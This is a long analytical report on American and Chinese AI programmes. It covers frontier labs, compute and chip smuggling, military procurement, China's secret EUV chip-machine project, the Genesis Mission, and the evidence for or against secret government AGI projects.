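Rebecca Gibbons (2026) made a different criticism that September in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, arguing that the nuclear comparison has prevailed over at least fifty others and is misdirecting AI policy. An American president alone can order a nuclear strike, and the weapons do the damage directly. The head of an AI company can also make a dangerous decision alone, but most of the harm would come later, when other people misused a model the company had released. Gibbons accepts that the comparison is a useful warning against giving one person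 so much responsibility. But officials who think of AI as a bomb may look for a guarded site and pay too little attention to models that anyone can download.

Some writers still find the history useful. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) says the bomb may be the only precedent that helps explain why people build something they believe could destroy civilisation. Tallarita searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the scientists' reasons and found them "eerily similar" to those of AI developers today. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) asked what eight decades of nuclear governance can teach about AI, including about verification, and argued that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

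The best reply to Tooze and Gibbons is that the comparison can be about how people judge a secretive rival, even if the technologies have little in common. Compton's mistake did not depend on the properties of uranium. An analyst who infers China's AI abilities from the number of advanced chips it can legally buy is relying on a single bottleneck, much as the CIA did with its estimates of Soviet ore in 1948. Smuggling, better Chinese chips or more efficient training could make the estimate too low.

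The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is weakest on detection. An atmospheric nuclear test spreads debris that an aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away, but training an AI model leaves nothing similar. Satellites can find large data centres, as they found missile sites, but they can't show what the chips inside are computing. AI is closer to biological weapons. The defectors Pasechnik and Alibek revealed Soviet work that photographs of the laboratories could not show, and the best evidence of a hidden AI programme might also come from someone who had worked in it. Analysts would then have to check that person's account against records such as chip purchases and electricity use, because a source can lie, as Curveball did about Iraq's biological weapons.

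## What is known about China's AI programmes?

Competing companies build nearly all of China's frontier models. The state influences these companies through investment, chips, electricity and permits, and it runs large programmes of its own in computing and chip-making.

### Who builds the models and who pays

The leading developers change places every few months. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook models from DeepSeek, Meta, OpenAI and the phone maker Xiaomi on one widely used index when it launched in October 2026. Companies from other industries are also developing models. Ant Group, best known for online payments, released a trillion-parameter model in February 2026, and the food-delivery company Meituan says it has trained one of the same size.

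Much of the money comes from these companies' other businesses. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. The hedge fund High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's early work. Zhipu and MiniMax raised money by listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Sales contribute much less than in America. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

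The Chinese state also invests in AI. It set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in January 2025, and investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu that year. Comparisons of private investment therefore leave out part of China's spending. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives Stanford University's figure for American private investment as $285.9 billion. Stanford's figure for China was $12.4 billion, but economists have estimated that Chinese government venture funds invested $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023. A reliable yearly total for state spending is hard to find because ministries, provinces, cities and state-owned firms have separate budgets.

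Several ministries share responsibility for directing AI. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, decides where the largest computing hubs go. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles chips and technical standards, and the Ministry of Science and Technology funds research. Companies must register a chatbot with the internet regulator before offering it to the Chinese public.

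The state also has its own laboratories, including Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. These laboratories looked as if they might lead the field in 2021, when the Beijing academy announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. Companies have since overtaken them, but the laboratories still publish models, data and software that the companies can use.

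Local governments compete to attract AI firms with cheap electricity, office space and vouchers that cover part of their computing costs. Many also built data centres after ChatGPT appeared, and some of these had few customers. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that some provinces had cut power bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips.

### Has Beijing pooled compute or merged laboratories?

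To run a single national AGI project, Beijing would probably need to put many of China's best engineers under one management and give them a large share of the country's advanced chips. There is no public evidence that it has done either.

The government has a national plan for computing, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which began in 2022. Under it, data centres in the energy-rich west serve eastern cities. According to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), China had 14 national supercomputing centres, 633 large data centres and 60 AI centres a year into the plan. A network that opened in December 2025 comes closer to pooling computing power. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, describes 34,175 miles of optical fibre that link computing in 40 cities, supposedly with 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre.

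If that figure is right, several sites could work together on one model. But a data network between cities does not give any one laboratory control of the chips it connects. News reports in July 2025 said the industry ministry planned to use such links to sell spare capacity from local data centres that stood mostly idle, which resembles a commercial market more than a crash programme.

Some government decisions have made compute scarcer for the laboratories. In 2025 regulators told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips designed for the Chinese market, which helped Chinese chipmakers. If the government had expected AGI within two years, it would probably have let its laboratories buy every chip they could get. It might have restricted purchases because it expected a longer contest and wanted to end its dependence on an American supplier first.

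Beijing has brought competing teams together in another industry. In July 2026, Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* reported that a little-known state company, Shanghai Aishengna, had absorbed teams from two developers of chipmaking machines. Aishengna had no website, but corporate records listed its two state-owned shareholders, its capital of 7 billion yuan and an address it shared with one of the developers.

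A merger of the main AI laboratories would be harder to hide. Zhipu and MiniMax would have to inform their shareholders, and customers around the world would notice if Moonshot or DeepSeek stopped improving its products. No such signs have appeared, which is fairly good evidence that the known laboratories remain separate. It is weaker evidence against a new laboratory staffed by people unknown to outsiders.

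### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates from 2026 of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from about two months to eight, depending on the model, the tests and how the gap is calculated. The longest comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government. In April 2026 it examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier.

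NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) compares models using a method from the statistics of school examinations. It gives each model a score for ability and each task a score for difficulty, choosing the scores that best fit the results. A lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

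In DeepSeek's own tests, however, V4 Pro was level with American models only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three sets of competition mathematics. But it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, and 32 per cent to 71 on hacking challenges.

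Private tests tend to show a larger gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune their models for public tests, and the questions sometimes end up in training data. A test also cannot distinguish between models once most of them score near 100 per cent. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones Chinese models did badly on. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* still warns that a US government body probably has a political agenda.

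Moonshot's Kimi K3 cast doubt on these estimates in July. American officials had been taking comfort in a lead of 6 to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a ranking based on users' votes. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a test of turning a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The results can differ because people may prefer a model's answers to everyday questions without ever asking it to break into a computer. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that month that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on hacking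 tasks in general, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Two indexes from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis, rank the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro differently against American models. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and three other American flagships scored 53. On the Progress Index, which Raschka used because it puts older and newer models on a common scale, K3.1 Pro only matched Claude Fable 5.1, which it had beaten on the Intelligence Index.

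The size of the gap also depends on the dates used to measure it. Fable 5.1 reached that level on 1 September. K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind if measured to the day customers could first use it, 64 days behind if measured to the day Moonshot released the weights, and 93 days behind if measured to 3 December, although the model had not changed.

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains another difficulty, which is that two models rarely have exactly the same score. Suppose that American models reach 300 points on 1 January and 340 on 1 April, and a Chinese model reaches 330 on 1 June. It is two months behind the first American model that beat it, but five months behind the last one that it beats. A straight line between the two American models gives a gap of just under three months. Raschka uses the first method, which gives the shortest gap.

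Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. These figures exclude unreleased models. If progress speeds up, the difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

### Chips, smuggling and rented compute

The gap in compute is much larger. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, counts as two.

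| Measure | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|
| Where the world's AI compute has gone since 2022 | 72% to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips |
| Huawei's output of AI compute in 2026 | Less than 4% of Nvidia's |
| Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median estimate of 660,000 |

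Huawei's greatest difficulty is memory. AI chips need fast memory to keep their processors supplied with data, and export controls limit China's access to it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte. Together these would give Nvidia about a hundred times Huawei's output, so Huawei's share could fall to about 1 per cent even while its production grows.

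For the next few years, American policy may affect China's supply of AI chips more than Chinese factories do. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Smuggling makes estimates of China's total AI compute uncertain. In customs records for 2024 and 2025, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI thinks this gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling. Its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be roughly a third of China's AI compute, which implies a total of about two million.

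The official Chinese figure is lower. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) quotes a national total of 788 exaflops (788 billion billion calculations a second) in June 2025, about what 800,000 H100s can deliver. Some difference is expected because the two totals have different dates and count chips differently. Owners of smuggled chips also have a reason not to declare them, which may lower the official figure.

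Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Epoch AI calculates each country's share by where the chips are, so training a Chinese model in a rented Malaysian data centre would not add to China's share. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* finds that the amount is unknown because cloud companies do not publish it. The American government may not know either, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that it should require cloud providers to check who their customers are.

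It is also unclear how well Chinese chips can train frontier models. Meituan says it used a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators for its trillion-parameter model. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this claim is plausible, and whether the remarks about Huawei's hardware in the leaked transcript of DeepSeek's investor meeting are.

China has a seventh of America's compute but is only months behind in AI. Catching up takes fewer resources than leading, and Chinese laboratories can learn from the outputs of American models. To do well on a test, a company also needs only enough chips for one successful training run. It needs many more to try out dozens of ideas or serve hundreds of millions of users, and Moonshot ran short of chips for these purposes in July.

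The compute gap could become more important as AI does more of the research. If two laboratories had equally good models, the one that could run seven times as many copies would then progress faster. People who expect this will see the shares of compute as the better guide to the future, while those who expect progress to depend on a few clever ideas will give more weight to the test scores.

### What the armed forces buy and test

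The People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants to fight "intelligentised" wars, in which AI speeds up everything from scouting to supply. Its purchases have been more mundane. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk et al., 2021), the CSET study of 343 AI contracts, found that the PLA was buying AI mainly for intelligence analysis, predicting when equipment would need repair, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in uncrewed vehicles. The study estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, in the same range as US military spending on AI at the time.

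A larger study by CSET's Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, published in September 2025, examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, which went to 1,560 organisations. State-owned arms companies and universities with military ties were prominent among them. But about three-quarters of the organisations that won more than one contract reported no state ownership, so the PLA evidently relies on a broad civilian market.

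Commercial language models have also reached the military. In 2024 researchers with links to the PLA's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, an intelligence tool they built on Meta's open-weight Llama model. A Reuters investigation in October 2025 found a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioning DeepSeek. The state arms maker Norinco had already shown a vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology and could drive itself on support missions at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds.

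The Pentagon's annual China report, published in December 2025, describes similar military uses, including uncrewed vehicles, intelligence, decision support, cyber operations and influence campaigns. It also says that Chinese language models have narrowed the gap with American ones. The Pentagon has an interest in describing a strong rival because it asks Congress for money to counter one, but the PLA's own notices support much of the report's list of military uses.

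In purchasing records, a tender shows that a unit wanted something and an award shows that it chose a supplier, but neither shows that the equipment arrived, worked or changed how soldiers operate. The speed of the Xi'an system, for instance, does not show whether its assessments were good. Sellers can also describe ordinary software as "intelligent".

The PLA makes its most sensitive purchases through classified channels. Neither CSET study reported an attempt by the PLA to train its own frontier model, but a secret attempt would be unlikely to appear in public tenders. The procurement records are therefore much better evidence about the PLA's everyday use of AI than about a hidden programme.

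### The secret chip-machine project

The best-documented secret programme connected with Chinese AI is developing chipmaking machinery. *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, December 2025) revealed that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. EUV machines fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce light with a very short wavelength, which mirrors focus to etch tiny circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML, the only commercial maker, charges around $250 million for each machine and has never sold one to a customer in China.

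The team finished its prototype in early 2025. The machine filled nearly an entire factory floor and generated the right kind of light, but it had not yet produced a working chip. Its main weakness was its optics, because the team could not obtain mirrors as good as those the German firm Zeiss makes for ASML. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

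Huawei coordinated thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes across the country. The Shenzhen team included former ASML engineers, and at least some recruits received identity cards with false names. One recruit was surprised to meet old ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. Huawei kept its teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing. Many employees slept at work during the week.

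This account comes mainly from two anonymous people with knowledge of the project, though others confirmed parts of it. Some public evidence is consistent with it. A group led by ASML's former head of light-source technology had filed eight Chinese patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, and a state optics institute was advertising "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. These records show that China was working hard on EUV, but they don't confirm that the Shenzhen machine existed or worked as described.

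By July 2026 the EUV machine was still years from production, according to Potkin. Aishengna had begun making an older type of machine, which uses deep ultraviolet light, and reportedly planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Analysts at the bank JP Morgan Chase pointed out that making a few machines is very different from making ones reliable enough for mass production. ASML took 18 years to get from its first EUV prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. China has the advantage of knowing that the technology works, and it also has parts from older ASML machines and people who have built them.

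The project's sources compared it to the Manhattan Project, and the comparison is reasonable in terms of secrecy and organisation. The project shows that Beijing can bring together companies, state institutes and thousands of people for a secret technical goal. It is not evidence of a hidden AGI project, because the machine has contributed nothing to today's Chinese models and China's aim of making its own advanced chips was always public. If anything, the project suggests that the leadership saw chip-making as the weakness most in need of a secret effort.

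### Do outsiders overlook other routes to AGI?

William Hannas, a former CIA specialist in open-source intelligence who now works at CSET, argues in a series of studies with Huey-Meei Chang and other colleagues that China is openly pursuing AGI by several routes at once. They say that analysts who count chips and compare chatbots notice only one of these routes, large language models. The others include brain-inspired AI, which copies features of the nervous system, such as neurons that send signals only when they have something to pass on, and embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Either might need fewer advanced chips than a large language model.

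*China's Cognitive AI Research* (Hannas et al., 2023) used expert assessments of Chinese scientific papers and concluded that the papers supported China's public claim to be working towards AGI. A January 2025 study examined Wuhan, where state-backed institutes and Huawei were trying to put AI into industry and public services throughout the city. The AI would learn from these surroundings, and other cities could later copy the approach.

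Evidence of these programmes is publicly available in journals and government plans and on institutes' websites. Outsiders miss it mainly because few of them read Chinese. If Hannas and colleagues are right, outsiders are not paying enough attention to public sources, and better spying would not correct that.

Later developments partly support them. Premier Li Qiang listed embodied AI as an industry of the future in the government's 2025 work report. That September, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation presented SpikingBrain, a family of brain-inspired language models trained on Chinese chips. Zhejiang University had just built a computer with more than two billion artificial neurons, about as many as a macaque's brain is thought to contain.

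There is much less evidence that these routes are close to AGI. The larger SpikingBrain model had 76 billion parameters, and its makers compared it with other open models of modest size, not with frontier models. Artificial neurons are far simpler than real ones, so their number is weak evidence of intelligence. Robots remain clumsy. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reported a success rate of 12 per cent on real-world tasks, according to Caixin Global. Chinese researchers applying for grants also have good reason to connect their work with AGI, a term that is ambiguous in Chinese.

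Brookings points out that chip shortages and Beijing's economic priorities also push developers towards other kinds of AI. A scientist may hope that robots will lead to AGI, while the ministry funding them mostly wants better factories. Hannas and colleagues have good evidence that some state-funded scientists are seeking AGI by these routes, but the companies with the most money still focus on language models. Their warning would become much more urgent if a brain-inspired system matched a leading model with a small fraction of the training compute.

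### Established, disputed and unknown

| Question | Standing | What could change or settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do competing companies build China's leading models? | Established | A forced merger, or leading researchers leaving several companies at once |
| Does the United States have several times China's AI compute? | Established | Very large exports of Nvidia chips, or far more smuggling than Epoch AI estimates |
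| Does the PLA buy commercial AI? | Established | Captured equipment or accounts from soldiers would show how well it works |
| How many months behind are Chinese models? | Disputed | Private tests that evaluators in both countries accept |
| When will China make chips with its own EUV machine? | Disputed | Chips in finished products that older machines could not have made |
| Can brain-inspired or embodied AI reach AGI sooner than language models? | Disputed | Results that outside laboratories can reproduce |
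| How much foreign compute do Chinese companies rent? | Unknown | Customer records from cloud providers |
| How good are the best unreleased Chinese models? | Unknown | Accounts from staff, or early access for independent testers |
| Does the PLA have a classified frontier model? | Unknown | A defector or leaked documents, supported by records of chips and electricity |

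## What is known about American AI programmes?

Private companies build the strongest American models, and the models they use internally are better than the ones they sell. The federal government buys AI from these companies and owns large supercomputers. Its best-known AI programme, the Genesis Mission, is a public effort to speed up scientific research. There is no public evidence that the government is building AGI in secret, although it classifies much of its military and intelligence work.

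### What companies have to disclose

Outsiders learned about two unreleased models in autumn 2026, one through journalists and the other from its developer. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short in safety tests. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on cryptography and revealed that an internal Claude model had found the results.

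American law does not generally require a company to announce a model that it uses only internally. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest. It makes large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. When they offer a new frontier model to outsiders, they must also publish a report on it. For internal models, they only have to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk, and the public has no right to see the summaries.

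Other states are adding to these duties. The Paypers, a financial news site, reported in November 2026 that from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act would require incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor may learn a good deal about a laboratory's internal models, but the published report will probably omit much of it.

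Voluntary safety reports have the same limitation. In October 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks from its own models. METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which was all that everyone else had. After seeing these examples, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Companies that sell shares to the public also have to tell investors about their main risks. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft share-sale document to the securities regulator. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* noted that the public version would have to cover the company's legal battle with the Pentagon. Infobae reported from a filing in October that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's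 code contributions in September. Investors need to know about large contracts, debts and lawsuits, but a company can usually satisfy them without publishing the test scores of its best internal model.

### What the Genesis Mission is for

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), relies on the president's existing powers and on whatever money Congress provides. A later president could cancel it without asking Congress. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the mission, said in June that Congress needed to spend more on research and write the mission into law, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

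In the order, Trump instructed the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories on one platform, which scientists would use to train models for particular fields and to build AI agents that test hypotheses. The order does not mention AGI. Gil's overall goal is to double the productivity and impact of research spending. Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists narrower targets, including reliable quantum computers by 2028 and commercially viable fusion power plants in the 2030s.

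Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but only "in urgency and ambition". He added that the wartime project had helped lay the foundations for the Energy Department and its national laboratories, which now run the mission. In a statement published by the National Energy Technology Laboratory, Energy Secretary Chris Wright named the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon landings as times when scientists and industry had responded when their country needed them. Apollo was public from the start, so Wright was evidently not thinking of secrecy.

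The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, objected that the Manhattan Project had one goal while the Genesis Mission had 26, ranging from fusion energy to digitising old nuclear records. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes more challenges, which the administration announced in July 2026. Researchers are to look for cures for childhood cancers, improve the electricity grid, search decades of space data for discoveries, and speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. The order requires the mission's platform to follow the rules on classified information.

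### Money and computers

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, says the mission began without additional funding. He found that the department's first $320 million of Genesis awards included research programmes older than the mission, and concluded that the department was relabelling existing spending. IFP agrees that most of the early money came from regular budgets, but identifies $265 million from a 2025 budget law for AI in science and nuclear security. Gil has rejected reports that his office is taking research funds for the mission, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

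The administration's budget request for 2027 gives the critics some support. It would cut funding for the department's Office of Science by 13 per cent. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, found that a separate $1.2 billion for three AI supercomputers and quantum computing would come from money Congress had already approved for hydrogen projects. IFP reported before the July summit that the House of Representatives seemed unwilling to provide the $1.2 billion.

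Larger sums followed at that summit, where the White House announced $5 billion from more than 15 agencies and the Department of Energy (2026) announced a further $800 million in commitments from companies and other partners.

| Date | Amount | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million | First awards, partly for older programmes |
| March 2026 | $293 million | A competition for research projects |
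| April 2026 | $1.2 billion | A budget request for supercomputers and quantum computing |
| July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Commitments from federal agencies |
| July 2026 | More than $800 million | Commitments from partners |
| October 2026 | $159 million | Awards to 12 of the larger research projects |

Some of these amounts probably overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the total. Even the largest is about a sixth of what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money, and less than 1 per cent of the $650 billion of AI spending that four American companies announced for 2026. Not all of the partners' commitments are cash. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that $40 million of the $60 million Microsoft promised was credit for its own cloud and AI services.

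The Genesis Mission's first new supercomputer, Lux, is at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, on the site of one of the Manhattan Project's plants. It has just over 4,000 AMD chips, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs it. For training AI, they are equivalent to roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 1 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, and about an eighth of that of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Only half of Lux's time goes to the mission, and the rest is for paying users, including AMD.

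Equinox, a machine planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, would have about 10,000 newer Nvidia chips. Solstice, also planned for Argonne, would have 100,000 chips, according to Nvidia and the Energy Department, which announced it in October 2025. That would give it about a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity, enough for a serious attempt at a large general-purpose model if the government wanted one.

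The Energy Department has been open about these machines. Lux entered the Top500 ranking in November 2026 in 14th place, whereas Chinese institutions have kept their fastest computers out of it. Even the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, announces its new computers. NNSA (2026) named the builder and chips of Mission and Vision, two computers planned for Los Alamos. But the weapons calculations that scientists run on such machines are classified.

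### What the mission has done so far

By October 2026 the Genesis Mission had selected 297 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes some of the larger ones. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer model of its fusion device to improve how the device runs. A team at the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, so that models trained on it can help engineer hardier crops.

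The department has also set up a consortium. Burt reported that it had more than 340 members in July, including 157 companies and 142 universities. StorageReview expected the first funded projects to start using Lux in October. After a year the mission had mostly chosen projects, signed up partners and installed equipment. It is too early to tell whether the mission will make research more productive, let alone double its productivity.

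In 2024 a commission proposed to Congress a programme to pursue AGI, whereas the Genesis Mission mainly applies AI to problems in science and engineering. IFP says ready-made language models will not be enough for many of the mission's challenges, and researchers will need to build specialised ones. The two programmes overlap a little, since the order creating the mission also calls for faster AI development and for computers that can train large models. The strongest general-purpose models still come from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which have signed cooperation agreements with the Energy Department.

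### Military and intelligence use

In its 2026 budget request, the Pentagon gave AI and autonomous systems their own section for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion. About $9.4 billion of this was for uncrewed aircraft, so the total cannot be compared with the $1.8 billion it requested for AI in 2024. The Pentagon also contributes to the Genesis Mission. The trade publication GovCon Wire reported that the Pentagon expected to commit more than $200 million to the mission in the 2026 financial year and over $1.3 billion in 2027, including money for a biosecurity project at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

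The armed forces mostly use commercial language models. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the maker of Grok, contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December it introduced GenAI.mil, a service for its staff that started with Google's Gemini and later added ChatGPT and Grok. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said staff could use it for research, formatting documents and analysing video.

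Claude was already running on the Pentagon's secure servers. In February 2026 newspapers reported that American forces had used it in the operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Court filings in June revealed that a government version of Grok had been part of Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing intelligence and choosing targets, during the war with Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Those figures show the pace of the campaign, but not how much Grok contributed or how often it was wrong.

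The public learned of both uses within months, one from journalists and the other from a lawsuit. It knows much less about the intelligence agencies' use of AI. The government publishes only the total of its intelligence budgets, $106.3 billion in 2024, and does not reveal how much goes to AI.

The reports about Venezuela led to an open conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, ended Anthropic's contract and declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to The Next Web, that label is normally for foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal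 appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, issued under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

The Pentagon's dispute with a supplier over terms of use suggests that it had no classified model of its own that was good enough to replace commercial ones. With such a model, it would have had less reason to fight. This is only moderate evidence, because the officials who buy software for the armed forces might not know about a secret model elsewhere in the government. The Pentagon may also have been fighting mainly over the principle that suppliers should not limit military decisions.

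### Government access to private laboratories

President Biden's 2023 order on AI used emergency powers to make companies report their largest training runs to the federal government, but Trump revoked it on returning to office. Federal testing of unreleased models now depends largely on the companies' consent. Under Trump's order of June 2026, for example, giving the government early access is voluntary.

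The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Some of these measures would be unnecessary if government inspectors had free access to the laboratories, so the Accord suggests that federal officials still know less about the best internal models than the companies do.

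On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its leader, Jay Clayton, oversees the intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence, so the force could bring them closer to the AI laboratories. But the main steps it has announced concern the companies' own controls and auditors, and do not amount to a government takeover of AI development.

### Is there a secret government project?

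There is no public evidence that the United States government is running a secret project to build AGI. Journalists have reported no such project, and no court case or former employee is known to have exposed one. The government also rents models from companies, asks to test them before release and argues in court with one of the best suppliers, which is easier to explain if it has no secret project of its own.

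Classification still prevents outsiders from ruling out a hidden project. They cannot tell whether an intelligence agency has trained a large model on intercepted messages, or what Biden ordered agencies to do in the secret part of his 2024 memorandum on AI. They also cannot see most of what companies build under classified contracts. The Pentagon does not acknowledge its most sensitive programmes and may brief only a few members of Congress on them. A missing budget line is therefore weak evidence that a programme does not exist.

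In the week of 30 November 2026, American officials urged organisations to replace their encryption faster because of unpublished discoveries. Britain's cybersecurity agency said that the discoveries affected cryptography now in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, a report by the news site The Record. The American officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but they did not reveal what the discoveries were.

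Anthropic published its own cryptography papers that same week, which made confusion likely. Their main result was a new attack on some kinds of lattice cryptography, a newer form of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack did not break the American standards based on lattices. The British agency said the undisclosed discoveries were separate from Anthropic's work.

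The warning is good evidence that the discoveries exist, because replacing encryption is expensive and officials in two countries would have little reason to alarm banks and hospitals over nothing. They also had a reason to withhold the details, since attackers could use them before organisations changed their systems. But outsiders cannot tell from the warning how serious the weakness is or whether AI helped to find it.

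Governments were hiding advances in cryptography long before AI could have made them, so the discoveries are not proof of a secret government AI. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ worked out public-key cryptography, which now protects most online shopping. Academics soon invented it independently, but GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997. The 2026 warning confirms that governments know something important about encryption that the public does not, but it contains no sign of an AGI project behind that knowledge.

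### How the American programmes look from Beijing

Two weeks after Trump launched the Genesis Mission, Li (2025) accepted in *America's Genesis Mission* that it makes sense for America to combine its scientific resources, but dismissed the Manhattan Project label as "little more than a political rallying point". Li Yan directs a technology and security institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank with close ties to the Ministry of State Security.

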